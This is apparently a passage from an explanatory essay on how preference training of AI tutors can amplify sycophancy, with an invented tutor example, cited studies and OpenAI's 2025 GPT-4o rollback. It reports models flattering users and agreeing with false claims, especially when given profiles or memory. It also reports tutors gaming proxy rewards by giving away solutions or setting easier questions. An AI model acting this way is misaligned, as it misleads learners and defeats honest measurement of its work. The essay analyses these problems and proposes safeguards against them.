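A model that did nothing but maximize this reward would always give the explanation. Developers therefore limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, called the reference model. One reason is that the reward is an estimate, and it is reliable only for replies similar to those the raters saw. The best compromise between a high reward and a small change is:

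**New probability of a reply = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z**

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point during training. A smaller β lets it move further. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result but trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

Neither formula includes a measure of student learning. The reward reflects whatever the raters chose, so the same procedure can produce a good tutor or a bad one.

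### A tutor that learns to explain too much

In an invented example, students average 55 on a delayed test if they get the explanation and 63 if they have to try first. Before training, the tutor gives each reply half the time, so the overall average is 59.

Students choose the explanation 70% of the time. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an explanation by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. The tutor then explains about 84% of the time, and the average score falls to 56.2. Always asking the question would have given an average of 63.

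*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the same reward gap has little effect on a model that rarely gives the favored reply before training. If the tutor had initially given explanations only 5% of the time, training would have raised this to 22%, and the average would have fallen only from 62.6 to 61.2.

A developer can also use the reward without retraining the model, by having the model draft several replies and sending the student the one with the highest reward. If half of all drafts are explanations, at least one of four drafts will be an explanation 94% of the time. The tutor would therefore explain 94% of the time even if students preferred explanations by only 51% to 49%, because this method depends on the order of the rewards, not the size of the gap.

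### When each learner has a separate reward

Most preference training assumes that everyone shares one reward and treats disagreement between raters as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026). But a 70% majority for explanations could mean that all students lean slightly toward them, or that some nearly always want them and others don't care.

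Personalized preference training makes the reward depend on the user as well as the reply. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes one such method, PAL, which represents each user as a weighted mixture of typical preference profiles and gives a higher reward to replies that fit the mixture. A simpler approach adds a written profile or stored memories to the model's instructions and requires no training for each user.

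In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that closely resembles the invented one. They trained one add-on to explain and demonstrate, and another to ask questions and let the student reason. A classifier picks one of the two after each student message. The students were simulated, each with a hidden preference for one style, and their reactions served as feedback. According to a language model that judged the conversations, the tutor fitted students' preferences better than fixed-style tutors did. The researchers also measured simulated satisfaction and factual errors, but not learning, so we can't tell from the results which students would have learned more from the style they didn't prefer.

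Suppose that in the invented example, half the learners choose the explanation 90% of the time and the other half are indifferent. The overall figure is still 70%. With β at 0.5, a personalized tutor explains to the first half about 99% of the time, and they average 55.1. It treats the indifferent half as it did before training, so they still average 59. The overall average is 57.0, 0.8 points higher than with one model for everyone.

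Personalizing therefore doesn't deepen the average loss here. It protects the indifferent learners from other people's preferences and concentrates the loss on those who most like easy help. This result depends on β:

| β | One model for everyone | Personalized, learners who like explanations | Personalized, indifferent learners | Personalized, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
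| 1 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 |
| 2 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 58.0 |

When β is 1 and the tutor starts by giving each of the two replies half the time, it ends up giving each reply exactly as often as students choose it, so personalizing leaves the average unchanged. With a smaller β, the tutor gives the more popular reply more often than students choose it. This hurts everyone under a single model, but under a personalized one the first group already gets almost nothing but explanations, so it can't do much worse. With a larger β, personalizing lowers the average slightly.

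The example also assumes that trying first is better for every learner. Suppose instead that the learners who like explanations are beginners, and for them the scores are reversed, with 63 for the explanation and 55 for the question. One model for everyone would then average 59, and a personalized model about 61. Research on expertise reversal makes this quite plausible, but the gain would come from adapting to how much learners know, which the tutor could check directly with a short problem.

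Finally, the example assumes that everyone finishes the lesson. If many students quit because of the question, 63 is the average only for those who stayed.

### Sycophancy in real systems

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. Suppose Ines makes the common mistake of saying that a resistor uses up some of the current, so less comes out than went in. A sycophantic tutor might praise her reasoning and move on.

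#### OpenAI's rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

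OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The company released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A tutoring company that compared two tutors by satisfaction alone could make the same mistake. In the invented example, it would probably release the tutor that explains 84% of the time.

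#### How much people prefer agreement

Human choices don't always favor flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

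When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters recruited in five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favored the less agreeable reply to such claims.

These are reasons to doubt that preference data necessarily produces a model that flatters. But the researchers didn't train models on the data, and training can amplify a small preference for agreement. In theory, if raters favor agreement by 55% to 45% and the model starts out agreeing half the time, it will agree 60% of the time after training with β at 0.5 and 88% with β at 0.1. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behavior in every setup they tried.

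#### What profiles and memory add

Even without further training, a model can become more agreeable when it has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement with doubtful claims. When a profile of the supposed user came just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the increase shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

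The users in that experiment were fictional, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations between 38 people and a chatbot. Five models gave personal advice with and without this background. Adding a memory profile of the user raised overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Some models also became more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so part of their increase may come from having any long conversation.

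Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested profiles and stored memories separately and together in 13 models. On average, personalization worsened their measure of sycophancy by 61.7% and their measure of how many useful options the models left out by 41.7%. Profiles also reduced accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking.

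A tutor with memory can also falsely agree about past conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of whether a model will confirm a memory that doesn't exist. If Ines wrongly says her tutor told her last week that resistors use up current, a sycophantic tutor might agree both that they do and that it said so.

None of these experiments measured learning, and most of the messages weren't about schoolwork. The near-zero results for some newer models suggest that developers can largely avoid the problem. But a developer has no good reason to assume that remembering more about a student is harmless until it has tested its own tutor with real profiles.

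### Other signals a tutor could learn from

A developer who doesn't want to train on students' preferences has several alternatives, each with its own shortcut:

| Training signal | How soon it is available | How a tutor could score well without teaching well |
|---|---|---|
| Students' choices or ratings | Seconds | Give fluent answers and agree |
| Ratings by teachers or AI judges | Seconds to days | Write replies that look like good teaching |
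| Predicted correctness of the student's next answer | Seconds | Ask easier questions |
| Simulated pupils' test results | Minutes | Give away the answer or exploit the simulation |
| Unassisted delayed test | Days to months | Teach only what is on the test |

#### Teachers and AI judges

Defenders of preference training can reply that the problem is the choice of raters, since experts may value good teaching over comfort. In the invented example, if teachers chose the question over the explanation 80% of the time, the same training and β would cut explanations to 6% and raise the average to 62.5.

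The preferences used to train a tutor can come from raters who follow teaching guidelines. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) tells its AI raters that a strong reply points out the student's mistake, doesn't simply give away the answer, and makes clear what to do next. A student in a hurry might well prefer a reply that just gives the answer.

This is a good reply to the objection that preference training always rewards easy help. But teachers who read a transcript, like those who compared the personality-matched conversations, still judge how the teaching looks and can't see what the student remembers a week later.

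AI judges can also reward agreement when given an innocent instruction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained a small model with rules that emphasized the value, and again with rules that emphasized its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the values were emphasized and 36.9% when their opposites were, with a gap of 6 points for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values because they expected this effect, and among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased agreement and others reduced it. Even so, a developer who wants a supportive tutor should read the grading rules before training on them.

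#### The student's next answer

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, replaced the human rater with a formula. They collected several possible tutor replies at each point in a set of mathematics conversations and scored each one:

**Score = λ × predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct + (1 − λ) × rating by GPT-4o**

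With λ at 0.5, they paired replies whose scores differed enough and treated the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained a small model on these pairs using DPO with a β of 0.1. The average predicted chance that a student would answer correctly rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor almost as highly as itself.

The trained tutor achieved this mainly by setting more manageable tasks. In one conversation, a student was confused about the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 for half a dozen. GPT-4o corrected the cost and asked her to recalculate the total profit. The trained tutor asked her for $50 divided by 2, which raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 59% to 84%. The smaller question may be a sensible first step for a struggling student, but a tutor that kept dividing problems this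 way would get many right answers while doing most of the reasoning for the student. GPT-4o's rating is the only part of the score that discourages this.

The evidence that students would learn more is weak. The same prediction model was used to help train the tutor and then to evaluate it, and the student messages in the data came from GPT-3.5. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer. On average they ranked the trained tutor's replies best, but their rankings barely agreed (0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scarlatos and colleagues say the lack of real students is their most significant limitation.

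#### Simulated pupils

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor in conversations with a simulated pupil and rewarded it for the pupil's success after the conversation. They subtracted a penalty if AI judges found that the tutor had given away the solution or otherwise taught poorly.

| Tutor | Rise in pupil's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
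|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to reveal solutions, which the simulated pupil could copy because it takes the test with the whole conversation still available. The pupil's success rate is therefore closer to a measure of practice with help than to the result of an unassisted test. The lower gain with the largest penalty could mean that pupils would learn less, or only that the simulated pupil had less to copy. Testing a simulated pupil that never forgets can't show which is true, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that the true measure is a delayed test of whether students can apply what they learned.

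*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated pupils to train a tutor to adapt. All but one type of pupil preferred a particular kind of help, such as a plan of the steps or a comparison of two approaches. If the tutor offered another kind, the software blocked its message and sent back a complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan. After training on several types, the tutor raised pupils' average test accuracy to 69%, compared with 49% for the untrained model.

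This experiment can't show that matching help to preferences improves learning, because the researchers built the pupils so that mismatched help never reached them. Some of the gain also wasn't due to matching. Pupils with no preference scored 76% with this tutor and 63% with a tutor trained only on pupils like them. Practice with varied pupils may have made the tutor better at explaining things overall, which would support giving everyone the same improved tutor. Human teachers preferred the trained tutor to the untrained one in 79.6% of comparisons, but they too were judging the teaching rather than its results.

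#### Delayed tests

A delayed test taken without help comes closest to measuring what a tutor is meant to achieve, but it is hard to train on. A student may exchange hundreds of messages with her tutor before a test, and her score doesn't show which of them helped. Adak and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easy for a model to learn from but also easy to game, and delayed results, which are noisy but closer to what the student has learned.

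Because of this noise, a developer needs about 3,100 learners to reliably detect a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions of a tutor, according to the formula used earlier for average effects. Training requires many such comparisons, whereas students can rate thousands of replies in an afternoon.

Delayed tests can mislead as well. A tutor can raise scores by drilling the kinds of question on the test. It can also appear to raise them if weaker students give up and never take the test. A developer would have to change the questions often and follow up with the students who quit.

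A simple compromise is to begin each session with a problem on last week's topic, without hints. One answer is a crude measure, but the tutor would collect many, and they would depend on what the student remembers. A developer could use these answers to check whether a faster signal is worth training on. Chang and colleagues did a limited check of this kind on their AI-judged teaching score. The score averaged 0.599 in conversations after which students did exercises and 0.560 in the others. The difference is small, and students who choose to do exercises don't necessarily learn from them.

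### Learners' right to choose

Another argument for following preferences, which doesn't depend on test scores, is that learners have their own goals. An adult who wants to fix a lamp tonight may reasonably prefer an explanation to a lesson that would help her more next month. A tutor that always overrules her treats her as a child. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the April update, likewise said that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

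The argument is strong when people know what they are choosing. But when Ines chooses between two replies, nobody has told her that one leads to a score of 55 and the other to 63. Her click shows which reply she likes at that moment. It isn't a decision to learn less, and she probably doesn't know that it will change how the tutor teaches her or other people.

Developers could ask people to think through their preferences first. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used a language model to guide people as they criticized an AI agent's behavior and worked out what they wanted from it. A second model used the conversation to predict their judgments of new behavior. In studies with 30 participants, its predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than without the reflection. The studies didn't measure learning, but a tutor could use a similar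 conversation to ask Ines whether she wants to finish tonight's homework or pass next month's exam, and explain how each choice would affect the help she gets.

A learner should also be able to change her mind. A setting such as "explain first" or "let me try first" respects her autonomy better than a hidden reward estimated from her clicks, because she can see the setting and switch it off. If the learner is a child, her teachers and parents could reasonably have a say too.

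### Designing a tutor around these limits

Developers can still train on preferences if they control what raters compare. If two replies offer the same steps and hints and differ only in their examples or tone, training on a student's choice can teach the tutor what she likes without teaching it to give away answers. If one reply also contains more help, the developer should leave the pair out or have it judged on which reply better supports learning.

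Shapira and colleagues derive a further protection, the smallest reward penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. For the invented tutor, the same approach would subtract about 0.85 from the reward for explanations and keep them at half of all replies. Scores would stay at 59 instead of falling to 56.2. Raising them closer to 63 would require a reward that favors letting students try first.

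The tutor should also decide what is true without using what it knows about the student. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles when a task calls for factual correction. A tutor could mark Ines's answer without access to her profile, then use the profile to choose an example for its reply. Before release, the developer could test the tutor on common mistakes, such as the belief that resistors use up current, with and without student profiles, and count how often it agrees with the mistakes in each case.

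To find out whether adaptation helps, the developer has to randomize the adaptation itself. Chance could assign each student to one of three versions of the tutor:

- the best uniform version
- the adaptive version, with the student's own profile
- the adaptive version, with another student's profile

All three groups would take the same delayed test without the tutor's help. The third group's borrowed profiles, like the wrong profiles suggested for testing PATS, would show whether a gain comes from the information about each student or from the rest of the adaptive version. If neither adaptive version beats the uniform one, the developer can't justify continuing to collect profiles on the grounds that they improve learning. The borrowed profiles should differ from the students' own only in traits and preferences, because giving a beginner an advanced student's knowledge record could harm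 the beginner.

A company could continue such tests after release. The system built by Chang and colleagues picked a teaching strategy by weighted lottery in about a fifth of live conversations and used its highest-rated strategy in the rest. If a developer records the odds in each lottery, it can later estimate how well students would have done if the system had chosen strategies differently. The company would need to tell students and schools about the experiment and stop using any version from which students clearly learn less.
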